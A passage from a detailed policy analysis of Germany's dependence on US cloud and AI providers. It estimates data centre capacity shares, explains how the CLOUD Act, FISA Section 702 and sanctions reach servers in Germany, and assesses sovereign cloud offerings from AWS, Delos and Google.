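That is about a third of all German capacity. Adding the smaller US and Asian providers brings the non-European share of the cloud to 85%, or about 1,230 MW, which is 41% of the national total.

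The true figure could be lower, because European providers may be cheaper and Borderstep's cloud category may include companies' private clouds. It could also be higher, because Frankfurt serves customers in neighbouring countries, so hyperscalers may have more machines there than German demand requires. Hyperscalers have 44% of data centre capacity worldwide, according to a Synergy figure in Borderstep's study, so a share between a third and two fifths is plausible for Germany.

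On this estimate, Germany is less dependent than the 70% figure suggests, because companies and authorities still run so much capacity themselves. But if non-European providers kept the same 85% of the cloud until 2030, they would run about 2,270 of Borderstep's forecast 5,040 MW. Their share of all German capacity would rise from 41% to 45%, even without European providers losing cloud customers to them, because the cloud is growing much faster than companies' own server rooms.

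If the expansion follows the existing market, Germany would become more dependent on foreign operators overall, even if some of the new data centres were European. That is a problem for the strong reading of Wildberger's claim.

### How much AI capacity Germans run

For AI, the usual starting point is a single news story. Reuters' *German start-up plans 30-megawatt AI data centre in boost to sovereign control*, from 10 March 2026, reports that a 30 MW plant planned by the German company Polarise in Bavaria would double Germany's "domestically-run computing capacity". If 30 MW would double that capacity, it must already be about 30 MW. Reuters gives Germany's total AI capacity at the end of 2025 as 530 MW, so the domestic share would be:

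30 ÷ 530 ≈ 6%

The 530 MW figure comes from Bitkom. The statement about doubling comes from Reuters, which names no source and doesn't list the data centres it is based on. Reuters also writes that the 12 MW plant Polarise opened in Munich in February had "already doubled" locally operated capacity. That would mean about 12 MW before February and 24 MW afterwards, which only roughly matches the first statement. At the end of 2025, the date of Bitkom's total, the domestic share may have been closer to 2%.

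Both percentages probably understate the total that Germans run. Bitkom's 530 MW figure includes high-performance computing, and the largest research machine, JUPITER at Jülich, has about 24,000 AI chips in its full configuration. Such chips draw several hundred watts each, so JUPITER alone probably needs more than 10 MW, which would be most of a 12 MW base. Borderstep also reports that German banks, insurers and pharmaceutical companies are building their own smaller AI systems. Reuters was therefore probably counting only computing that companies offer commercially.

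A very low figure is believable for that commercial market. In Borderstep's 2025 study, the largest known commercial AI data centre in Germany belonged to the AI company Aleph Alpha and had 512 chips, about a fiftieth as many as JUPITER. The German government also writes in the plan that the country has hardly any commercial AI capacity so far.

If research centres and companies' own systems added a hypothetical 50 MW, the German-run share would be 80 of 530 MW, or about 15%. "Domestically-run" presumably means run by German companies, so a French operator in Frankfurt would count as foreign even though it is fully subject to EU law.

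It is also uncertain who runs the other 500 MW or so. Reuters writes that non-German providers operate much of the 530 MW. Borderstep assumes that hyperscalers are installing AI systems in their German data centres but has no data on how many. The 6% is therefore best read as a rough figure for German companies' commercial AI capacity, and the remaining 94% may not all belong to hyperscalers.

### European shares in 2030

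The 6% can still serve as a starting point for testing how much difference the build-out could make. Quadrupling 530 MW gives 2,120 MW, which means adding 1,590 MW. If European operators start with 30 MW and build a fraction *p* of the addition, their share in 2030 is:

(30 + *p* × 1,590) ÷ 2,120

| European share of the addition | European-run capacity in 2030 | European share of the total | Run by others |
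|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 125 MW | 6% | 1,995 MW |
| 25% | 428 MW | 20% | 1,693 MW |
| 50% | 825 MW | 39% | 1,295 MW |

The calculation counts the 30 MW as all existing European-run capacity, so it leaves out other European companies and probably research centres. Starting with 80 MW instead would raise the middle scenario's result only from 20% to about 23%. Because three quarters of the capacity in 2030 would be new, the result depends mostly on who builds from now on.

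In the middle scenario, European operators would build a quarter of the added capacity, which is about 400 MW, or thirteen plants of the size Polarise plans in Bavaria. They would have to build about 65% of the added capacity to run more than half of Germany's AI capacity in 2030.

The capacity run by non-European operators grows in all three scenarios. Even if Europeans build half of the new capacity, it rises from 500 MW to almost 1,300 MW. Whether Germany would be less dependent in that scenario depends on the measure. The European share would have risen more than sixfold, and customers would have many more alternatives if a US provider cut them off. But German companies would probably also run far more of their work on foreign-operated systems than they do today.

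For a hospital or a bank, the absolute size of the European alternative may matter more than its share. If 825 MW of European-run AI computing were available to rent, a customer could plausibly move its most important systems there in an emergency. With 125 MW, capacity would soon run out if many customers tried to move at once. Neither the percentage alone nor the government's target, which is the same in every row, shows whether the alternative is large enough.

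### How much the plan adds to the forecast

Borderstep published its forecast for 2030 four months before the cabinet adopted the plan. The plan's overall target of 5,960 MW is 920 MW above that forecast. Its AI target is at most 100 MW above Borderstep's AI forecast, and slightly below it if the government uses a baseline of 500 MW instead of 530 MW.

According to the government's preferred forecaster, most of the growth that Wildberger presents as strengthening sovereignty was already on its way in March. Other forecasts vary widely. One study cited in the plan expects between 0.8 and 5.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2028, depending on how ambitious Germany is.

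Borderstep warned that scarce grid connections, uncertain regulation and slow permits could hold back the forecast expansion, and the plan addresses all three. In the November 2026 study, about 80% of the operators and experts surveyed named limited grid capacity as the biggest challenge. If the forecast comes true because of the government's measures, the plan deserves some credit for its AI target, even though the target only matches the forecast.

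Wagner defended the build-out when Bitkom presented the study. Demand for computing will grow anyway, Wagner said, so if Germany lacks data centres, the machines will be abroad and "we will simply become more dependent". This is a fair reason to build in Germany, and it supports the modest reading of Wildberger's claim. But it only concerns where the data centres are, not who operates them.

Meeting the government's overall target would also raise Germany's share of European capacity from about 18% to about 21%, if the rest of Europe grew as expected. Bitkom expects European capacity to grow by about 70% to 28,000 MW by 2030, according to stol.it's *Europa bleibt bei Rechenleistung hinter USA und China*. If Germany's capacity grew as Borderstep forecast, its share would stay at about 18%.

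The projects already announced seem to be nearly enough for Germany to reach the target. By autumn 2025, companies had publicly announced projects totalling almost 5,500 MW, nearly twice the existing capacity, though Borderstep expects that some will never be built. Since there are more projects than grid connections, the European share in 2030 will depend largely on which companies get connected first.

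## How foreign law and sanctions reach data centres in Germany

If US companies run roughly a third of Germany's computing, it matters whether the US government can act through them. Wehnes is right that US law still applies to a Google or Amazon data centre in Frankfurt. That law gives the US government three different powers. Criminal investigators can demand files, intelligence agencies can demand communications, and sanctions can require a company to drop a customer. A defence against one of these powers may not work against another.

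The most thorough German analysis of the first two is a legal opinion by the University of Cologne. The federal interior ministry commissioned it, and it dates from March 2025, according to *US Access to Cloud Data*, a blog post by the cloud company ayedo.

### Criminal investigations under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 amended the Stored Communications Act, which regulates how US investigators get data from communications and cloud providers. The core rule, reproduced in govinfo's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, is that a provider must preserve and disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

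For a German company's files on an Amazon server in Frankfurt, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. A US prosecutor asks Amazon to preserve the files. Amazon has to keep a copy for 90 days, and the prosecutor can extend this by another 90.
2. The prosecutor applies to a US judge for a warrant and shows probable cause, meaning good reason to think that the files contain evidence of a crime. The law sets a lower bar for customer details and connection records, and for some older content.
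3. The prosecutor serves the warrant on Amazon in the United States. Nobody has to ask a German court or authority.
4. Amazon checks whether it controls the files and whether it has grounds to object.
5. Amazon copies the files and hands them over. A secrecy order may forbid it to tell the customer for some time.

Jurisdiction over Amazon, Microsoft and Google is easy to establish because all three have their headquarters in the United States. It is harder to establish what legally counts as control of data. According to the Cologne opinion, some US courts ask whether a company has the practical ability to get the data, while others ask whether it has a legal right to it. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, also finds that this important phrase has no clear definition.

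US courts have often read "control" broadly. In 1959 a federal appeals court held that a bank controls a branch's records if any of its officers can have them sent to head office for a business purpose. The Cologne lawyers conclude that a US parent normally controls its German subsidiary in this sense. A court could therefore order Amazon to instruct its German subsidiary to deliver the data, and could impose fines or criminal penalties if Amazon refused. Some US companies now sell cloud services with a corporate structure meant to remove this control.

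Microsoft refused to give the US government emails stored on a server in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law at the time did not apply abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act while the government's appeal was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed the case as moot.

HSToday's *Clouds Remain Over Cross Border Data Storage Amid Calls for International Model* sets out the US government's position that the CLOUD Act restored the practice from before 2016 and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. It adds that the Budapest Cybercrime Convention requires every member state, which includes Germany, to have the same power over providers on its territory. The EU has since adopted the same principle in its e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026 and lets European investigators demand data from providers that serve the EU, wherever the data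 is. The CLOUD Act is therefore less unusual than its reputation in Germany suggests, though the US is unusual in how many of the world's cloud providers are within its reach.

### Objections and the conflict with EU law

The CLOUD Act gives providers a right to object when a warrant would make them break another country's law. The right applies only to the laws of countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States, and the Cologne opinion lists only the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU has negotiated but not reached one. The opinion concludes that a company in Germany currently cannot object on this ground.

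A provider can still ask the judge to weigh the two countries' interests under older case law. In the leading example, from 1968, a US appeals court ordered First National City Bank, today's Citibank, to produce records from its Frankfurt branch, although the bank argued that this would breach German bank secrecy. The judges considered the two states' vital interests, the hardship for the bank, where it would have to act, its nationality, and how likely each state was to get its rule obeyed. They ruled against the bank largely because it risked only private lawsuits in Germany, not criminal penalties.

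A cloud provider now has a better argument about hardship. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Illegal transfers can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the US prosecutor asks the German authorities, who obtain the data under German law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) reports that foreign governments found this process too cumbersome for the amount of electronic evidence they needed.

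Article 48 leaves only limited room for other legal grounds for a transfer. According to a paper by the BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the EU's data protection bodies took the provisional view in July 2019 that disclosures under the CLOUD Act were lawful only under very narrow conditions.

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, extends similar protection to non-personal data, such as machine readings or engineering designs. Cloud providers must take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. If no treaty covers a foreign order, they may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate and lets a court review the provider's objection. A warrant about one named suspect might meet these conditions,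 but a broad intelligence demand probably would not.

Neither article binds a US judge, but together they make it riskier for a provider to obey the judge's order. This gives the provider a reason to contest the order and a legal argument for doing so. If it loses, it must still violate either the order or the articles.

### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies compel US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Unlike a CLOUD Act warrant, this does not require a suspected crime. It affects hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

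The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that names the categories of intelligence they want and the procedures for collecting it. A special court that meets in secret reviews the certification, which lasts up to a year. The agencies choose individual targets without the court's review and send directives to the providers. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court, but faces penalties for contempt if it loses and still refuses to comply.

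The permitted purposes include collecting information related to terrorism, espionage and the conduct of US foreign affairs. The Cologne lawyers think the foreign affairs clause leaves hardly any real limit. It could plausibly cover a German trade official's emails about tariffs, or the emails of a manager whose company exports to China.

In 2024, Congress widened the group of companies covered. Two years earlier, a cloud data centre operator had refused a directive because it did not consider itself a communications provider, and the court had agreed. The new definition includes almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. A US colocation company in Frankfurt has no password to its tenants' servers, but its technicians have physical access to them, which might be enough for a directive under the new definition.

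Section 702's reach over servers outside the United States is less certain than the CLOUD Act's. The Universität zu Köln writes that Section 702 applies if a US company controls the server, relying on a 2021 memo by the US law professor Stephen Vladeck. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the programme as *domestic* surveillance of people abroad. Data that never leaves Frankfurt may therefore be somewhat safer than data that passes through Virginia, though customers can seldom check which route their data takes.

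Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after the US Congress failed to renew it. Collection continued because the court had reportedly approved a new certification in March, and the transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they run out. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the court can still compel providers to comply, and providers are still protected from customers' lawsuits. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public.

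*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, they will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a large improvement for ordinary German companies, but it may not last long, or even happen. In November the heads of the intelligence services and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the privacy site anoni.net. In June two senior senators had suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

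Most of the law's critics want agencies to need a warrant before they search the collected material for Americans' data, but this reform would do little for Germans. One bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could help European customers indirectly.

Executive Order 12333 also allows US agencies to collect data abroad without the operator's help, whoever runs the data centre. The National Security Agency has confirmed that this includes exploiting weaknesses in telecommunications equipment. German ownership gives a cloud no legal protection from such collection. The cloud has to rely on good security, and a small provider may well have worse security than Google.

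### How often it happens

On 10 June 2025, a committee of the French Senate questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened.

European campaigners usually quote the first half of that answer. Beckedahl (2026), in *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, uses it against Wildberger, who had said on television on 1 November that no data would leak from the sovereign offerings of US providers. The testimony is good evidence about the law, because a company's lawyer under oath has every reason to be exact, and he confirmed what the Cologne opinion says. But it also suggests that no such disclosures have actually taken place.

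Other providers give similar answers. Amazon said in 2025 that no US demand had led it to disclose business or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting in July 2020. Microsoft has promised to challenge every government demand for a business or public-sector customer's data where it has a lawful basis. This promise is more believable than most corporate promises because Microsoft fought for years over the Irish emails.

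Five years without a case is reassuring, but it is possible to say roughly how much. If such disclosures happened at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in five years would be:

e^(−5λ)

This falls to 5% when λ reaches 0.6, so Amazon's record is compatible with a true rate of up to about one disclosure every 20 months among all its foreign business and government customers. Even at that rate, the yearly risk for a typical German machine builder would be tiny.

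The calculation depends on the future resembling the past, which people in Berlin doubt, and on figures that outsiders can't check. US law lets companies publish the number of national-security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay, and a customer under secret surveillance doesn't find out. The low numbers are therefore better evidence about criminal warrants than about intelligence collection.

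### When customer-held keys help

Providers also reply that customers can encrypt their data and keep the keys. Whether this works depends on where the key is. If the provider creates and stores it, a court can order the provider to use it. Many clouds let customers manage a key inside the provider's own key service. This makes keys easier to organise and audit, but the provider's machines can still decrypt the data. Protection is stronger if the customer encrypts the files on its own computers and uploads only the encrypted versions.

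In that case the provider probably has no "possession, custody, or control" of the readable data, according to the Cologne opinion, and the Stored Communications Act does not forbid the arrangement. The legal office of the Swiss canton of Bern concludes in *Verfassungs- und völkerrechtliche Vorgaben der Bekanntgabe von Personendaten ins Ausland* that public authorities may put personal data in a US provider's cloud only if they encrypt it and manage the keys themselves. Because of the CLOUD Act, this rule applies even if the servers are in Switzerland.

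The Cologne lawyers warn that a provider that deliberately locks itself out of its own cloud could face fines or harsher penalties, because US courts expect companies to preserve evidence that they know may matter in a case. The risk falls mainly on the provider, since the customer's files stay unreadable even if a judge punishes the provider. However, the prospect of punishment may make providers less willing to offer such a service.

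This protection suits backups and archives, but not a hospital's live patient database or an AI model that answers questions about the hospital's records. While a computer works on such data, its memory holds the readable version and usually the key. The provider runs the software that divides each physical server among customers, and that software can normally copy the memory. An external key server doesn't prevent this because it has to release the key whenever the work begins.

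Confidential computing is the usual way to keep a cloud provider from reading a customer's data while processing it. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip. The chip also produces a signed report on the software it is running, and the customer's key server releases the customer's own key only if the report matches the expected values. The provider's software can then read memory only in encrypted form. Newer Nvidia chips can do this for AI models as well.

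Confidential computing requires the customer to trust the company that made the chip and signed its certificates, which is usually Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American. It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack on current Intel and AMD chips that used home-built equipment costing less than $1,000, and a cloud provider has the access and the money to do the same. Confidential computing makes secret copying much harder to do and easier to notice, but it can't rule it out when a determined provider is acting under a court order. The provider also still sees who logs in, when, and how much data they move.

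If the provider closes the account, no form of encryption keeps the service running. The customer still has the keys but can no longer reach the encrypted files.

### European companies with business in the United States

A German operator avoids the problem of a US parent, but its own business may bring it under US jurisdiction. US courts can have general jurisdiction over a foreign company, which covers any dispute but requires very close ties to the United States, or specific jurisdiction, which requires much weaker ties but covers only disputes connected with the company's activities there.

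In 2018 a US federal appeals court ruled that a US company could sue Scrutinizer, a small German software company, in the United States, although Scrutinizer had no office or staff there and charged in euros. Scrutinizer had not blocked Americans from using its English-language website, and over several years it had gained 156 US customers, who brought in just under $200,000. The court decided that this was enough. The case was about a trademark, so it does not show that a prosecutor could have demanded German customers' files. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court had refused to let Californian courts hear a claim against Daimler about events in Argentina, although a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California.

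The larger European providers have much closer ties to the United States than Scrutinizer does. Hetzner rents out servers in Virginia and Oregon, and SAP and Deutsche Telekom both have very large US businesses. A US court would probably treat a German hospital's files at Hetzner as unconnected with the company's US servers, but a prosecutor could still try to obtain them, and Hetzner would have US assets to lose. According to the Universität zu Köln, it is hard to imagine how anyone would enforce an order against a provider with no connection to the United States.

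Countries other than the United States also try to obtain data stored abroad. In September 2025 a court in Ontario refused to withdraw a Canadian police order that required the French company OVHcloud to produce data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had objected that French law forbade it to comply.

The German IT association BITMi, whose members compete with the hyperscalers, responded to the Cologne opinion by recommending companies that are based, managed and owned in Europe, according to EGOTEC's *Data sovereignty with cloud software*. This advice is reasonable, but to be fully effective it would also have to require that the companies have little or no US business, which would rule out most European providers big enough to replace a hyperscaler.

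### How sanctions stop a service

Sanctions can end a cloud service without a judge's approval, whereas a demand for data leaves it running. Under a 1977 law, the US president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order. The Treasury then puts people, companies or organisations on a list. Americans and American companies may not provide funds, goods or services, including email accounts, to those listed or to companies at least half owned by them. A provider that keeps such an account open risks heavy fines even if the breach was an accident, so it has a strong incentive to close the account before investigating.

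A separate German subsidiary is usually not a "US person" under these rules, except in the programmes on Iran and Cuba. In theory, Microsoft's German GmbH could therefore keep serving a customer on the sanctions list. But its parent and any American colleagues could not approve or support this, and the service would hardly work without the parent's control plane. The US Treasury can also penalise foreign companies that cause an American company to break the rules.

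The EU's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits obeying certain foreign sanctions. It covers only US laws listed in an annex, which for most of the statute's history concerned Cuba and Iran.

### Recorded cut-offs

The best-known case began in February 2025, when President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The first person listed was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft disputes part of this, saying that it never stopped its services to the Court and that it was in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It has not said publicly who carried out the disconnection.

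For Germany, it is not very important whether Microsoft closed the account or the Court did so to protect its contract. Either way, a senior official in an EU country lost his email because of a decision in Washington, and the Court's location in the Netherlands did not prevent it. The Court as a whole kept its email, so the case is evidence that individual accounts can be suspended, but not that a whole institution can be shut down.

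The United States later sanctioned several of the Court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that US companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, although he lives and works in Europe. The Court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software.

The second case began on 18 July 2025, when the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery operator in which the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49%. A few days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi and argued that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor US law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service at the end of the month, before the court ruled, and never explained its legal reasoning in detail.

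The law was unclear in the Nayara case, and Microsoft appears to have suspended service first and reconsidered under pressure. The case also shows that a large industrial company can lose its email for about a week without any order from the US government. But a German company is unlikely to face the same problem in the same way, because Germany helps make EU sanctions.

US sanctions could also affect data centres in Germany. Rosneft owns the majority of the refinery in Schwedt, which supplies much of Berlin's fuel and has been under German government trusteeship since 2022. When the United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025, the refinery's banks and suppliers had to ask whether they could still deal with it. The US Treasury issued a licence within about a week, but it was temporary, so the refinery still depended on US permission. No cloud account is known to have been closed.

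A provider may also withdraw services under its own rules. In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the military had used a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Many Europeans approved, but Microsoft had used the same power to cut off a customer, in this case without a government order.

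According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, US export controls made Anthropic's AI models Mythos and Fable unavailable in June 2026, and the government lifted the controls at the end of that month. The controls restricted a product rather than targeting a specific customer.

US sanctions can also lead a German operator to cut off a customer served over German cables, despite an EU law meant to prevent this. In 2018, after the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. Telekom Deutschland's parent group, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued under the EU law, known as the blocking statute. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that such a termination can be void, but that German judges must also consider whether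 keeping the contracts would cause the company disproportionate losses.

None of these customers was a German ministry, hospital or ordinary company. The cases prove that providers can cut off customers in Europe within days, and that sanctions give them a reason to. They don't show how often this happens, because reporters hear mostly about prominent victims and nobody publishes how many accounts providers close. They are also weak evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict between the US and Germany, since there hasn't been one since cloud services came into use.

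The most likely German targets of US sanctions are probably individuals and small organisations that annoy the US government. In December 2025 it barred the two heads of HateAid, a Berlin organisation that helps victims of online abuse, from entering the United States, and accused them of censoring Americans. A visa ban doesn't require any company to close their accounts, but if the US Treasury put them on its sanctions list, US cloud providers would have to stop serving them, wherever the servers were.

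## Sovereign clouds sold by US companies

US providers have responded to these worries with sovereign clouds, which they advertise as protected from foreign access or interruption. They differ mainly in how much of the daily operation the US company hands over. Amazon assigns it to its own German subsidiaries, while Microsoft supplies its software to an SAP subsidiary that runs the service. Google's versions range from extra controls on its ordinary cloud to software that customers run on computers with no connection to Google.

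### Amazon's cloud in Brandenburg

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened on 15 January 2026. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026) describes it as an independent cloud, located entirely in the EU and separate from Amazon's other cloud regions.

Four German companies run the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One employs the staff, one owns and operates the data centres, one holds the digital certificates, and the fourth, which Amazon owns, is the parent of the other three. A customer in the EU signs its contract with Amazon's existing European company in Luxembourg rather than with any of the four.

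Only AWS employees who live and work in the EU may enter the data centres, provide technical support or control daily operations, and AWS is gradually limiting these jobs to EU citizens. The control plane is also separate. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* explains that the cloud has its own user accounts, billing and security centre, and that metadata, such as the list of a customer's users and their access rights, also stays in the EU. An Amazon technician in Virginia therefore has no login with which to read the files of a German bank that uses this cloud or close its account, and would have to ask a colleague in Brandenburg.

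It is less clear when that colleague could refuse. The owner of a GmbH can normally replace its managing directors and give them binding instructions, although they don't have to obey an unlawful order. AWS says that both managing directors must act in the interests of the German company, but one of them, Stefan Hoechbauer, also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. A five-member advisory board is meant to provide expertise and accountability. According to Amazon, three of its members at launch were Amazon employees and two were independent. The German managers would have good legal grounds to resist an order that violates the GDPR, but much weaker grounds to resist an instruction to end one customer's service if the contract allows it.

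Amazon still writes the software. Checked copies of the source code and updates enter the EU through a controlled transfer interface, and only a few approved kinds of routine information leave through it, according to Becker (2026) in *AWS*, an article for the German site it-daily.net. A copy of the source code is also kept in the EU. If Amazon stopped sending updates, the staff in Brandenburg could use this copy to fix security holes themselves, provided they had enough engineers who understood the code and the servers accepted software that these engineers had signed.

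AWS also tries to keep its own staff away from the data. Its servers use a system called Nitro, which gives operators no technical means of reading what customers are computing. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and NCC Group confirmed that it gives operators no such access. The review is useful outside evidence, but it covers only the design at the time, which whoever writes the updates could in principle change.

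The new cloud started with 90 of about 240 AWS services, though it cost slightly less than the standard service in AWS's model calculations, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. Existing customers have to open new accounts, which don't work with their old ones, and move their systems over. All the main data centres are in Brandenburg. The German authorities' siting criteria call for backup sites in a different area, so discussions with compliance departments are likely, according to european.cloud's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*. Smaller extensions in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal should follow.

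### The disconnection test

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's federal cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), spoke at the launch in Potsdam. She praised AWS's technical and organisational measures, which she would like to see at every company the BSI works with. But the cloud is also supposed to work when every connection to the United States is cut, and Plattner said, "We have to test this now." According to heise online, the first customers had already been using the cloud for about six weeks.

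AWS announced a test of its own for Saturday, 24 October 2026. For several hours, its sovereign cloud would run without Amazon's private worldwide network, which it normally uses for better performance and reliability. Traffic would instead go through the cloud's own internet connections with European providers. AWS would also switch off the interface for transferring code and updates. A team of EU residents would carry out the whole test using only the sovereign cloud's hardware and software. According to Becker, AWS warned customers of brief interruptions at the start and end.

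This is a sensible test of the network, and most vendors have never tried anything like it in public. However, a few hours are too short to find problems that develop slowly. Suppose that a forgotten component has to contact a server in the United States once every 30 days, for example to renew a licence. A six-hour test at a random time would catch it with a probability of only

6 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 0.8%

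A 30-day test would be certain to catch it. AWS also planned the exercise itself, with its parent's agreement, and normal service was due to return the same day. In a real conflict, Amazon might be ordered not to help. The exercise is therefore some evidence that the cloud can survive a cut cable, but it shows very little about whether the cloud could survive a lasting break with Amazon.

### Delos Cloud

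Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP, offers Microsoft's Azure and office programs to German public authorities. It owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and licenses the products, while Microsoft contributes the technology, according to btw.media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity*. The German IT company Arvato Systems provides staff and advises authorities on moving to the platform.

The system is physically separate from Microsoft's own cloud. The BSI monitors and controls its outgoing traffic, including telemetry, the technical reports software sends to its maker, according to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*. Microsoft therefore can't log in to copy an official's files or close a mailbox. Delos is less exposed to US control than the Brandenburg cloud because the people with the passwords work for a German company with a German owner. The US government could still put pressure on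 SAP, which has a large business in the United States, but SAP also has a lot to lose in Germany.

Delos is supposed to keep working in a crisis without updates from Microsoft, but security would probably limit how long it could do so. Microsoft publishes security fixes every month, and attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaws that were fixed. If Delos stopped receiving fixes while other customers still got them, each monthly release would help attackers find holes in Delos. Administrators could close some outside connections, but not all, because a ministry needs to receive email. A few weeks without updates would probably be manageable, but many months would be dangerous.

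The service is also late. Delos Cloud (2024) planned to offer authorities a cloud from 2025 that would fully meet the BSI's requirements for cloud platforms. Its first operations centre, near Gütersloh, opened in September 2025 and the second, near Leipzig, in January 2026, but the data centres were still in final preparation at that point, according to btw.media, which cites the company's releases. Customers will probably also get new functions later than in the ordinary Microsoft cloud, because Delos has to add each one to a separate system. A smaller cloud with its own buildings and staff is also hard to run as cheaply as Azure.

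Microsoft also sells versions that do not involve SAP. On 20 October 2026 it expanded an offer that lets customers run Azure software and AI models in their own buildings without a connection to Microsoft, and hold their own encryption keys. European staff oversee access by Microsoft's operators. Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026) distinguishes between this kind of operational control and real independence from the supplier. Microsoft still decides what the software can do and what it costs, even though the customer controls who logs in.

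### Google's versions

Google and T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, jointly offer a sovereign cloud that runs on Google's public cloud, according to a Bundestag paper. T-Systems manages encryption keys and some of the access controls, but Google operates the machines. T-Systems can withhold a key but can't keep the service running on its own, so the offer protects customers' data much better than it protects them from losing the service.

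Google's other approach is air-gapped software, which runs on computers with no network connection to Google or the public internet. The customer, or a company it chooses, operates the machines and brings in updates through a controlled transfer. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, ordered this version in 2025.

The reported plan for the intelligence services seems to follow the same model. It covers the BND (foreign intelligence), the Verfassungsschutz (domestic intelligence) and the MAD (military counter-intelligence), according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. Beckedahl raised the danger of pressure through updates, which is real but limited for an air-gapped system. A manipulated update could damage the system or stop it from working, but it couldn't send secrets to the United States because the system has no connection to outside networks. The agencies could also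 delay an update and test it first. If Google refused to supply more updates, the agencies would still have a working system, but it would slowly become outdated.

| Service | Owner of the operator | Who can log in to run it | Who writes the updates | If the US connection ends | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon staff who live in the EU | Amazon | Built to continue; AWS planned a test of several hours | Fewer services than ordinary AWS |
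| Delos Cloud | SAP | Delos and Arvato staff | Microsoft | Built to continue without updates | Late start; only for public authorities |
| Google with T-Systems | Google, with T-Systems controlling keys | Google staff, within limits that T-Systems helps to enforce | Google | Depends on Google's cloud | Little protection against a shutdown |
| Google's air-gapped software | The customer or its chosen partner | The customer's or partner's staff | Google | Needs no connection in normal use | The customer has to provide and run its own site |

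### What examiners have checked

Most claims about these designs come from the companies that sell them. The main outside evidence concerns security, which is related to sovereignty but can exist without it. A US-run cloud may be very hard for criminals to break into while its operator still has to obey US courts.

The AWS cloud has passed several security audits. Its first certificates covered 69 services and included a report under C5, the BSI's catalogue of security requirements for clouds. Private auditors, rather than the BSI, check whether a cloud meets them. The reports were Type 1, which assess whether the right controls exist at one point in time. Type 2 reports, which assess whether the controls work over a longer period, were still to come. heise online also noted that nobody had independently verified whether the cloud's separation from the rest of AWS meets the BSI's requirements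 in practice.

In September 2026 AWS announced that NATO had approved its services in all member states for "NATO Restricted" information, the lowest of NATO's classification levels (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*). The approval followed an evaluation by Spain's CCN, a national security authority, and concerns AWS services in general. Because the United States belongs to NATO, the approval does not show whether a cloud can keep data from the US government.

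The BSI tried to close this gap on 27 April 2026 with a second catalogue, the Criteria Enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A). heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign* explains that C5 covers a service's security, while C3A is meant to let users check whether the service is sovereign. The criteria cover strategy, law and jurisdiction, data, operations, the supply chain and technology. They include who controls the provider, where its staff are and whether the service can continue when outside support stops, according to arc42's *C3A*. Providers can prove compliance through an audit.

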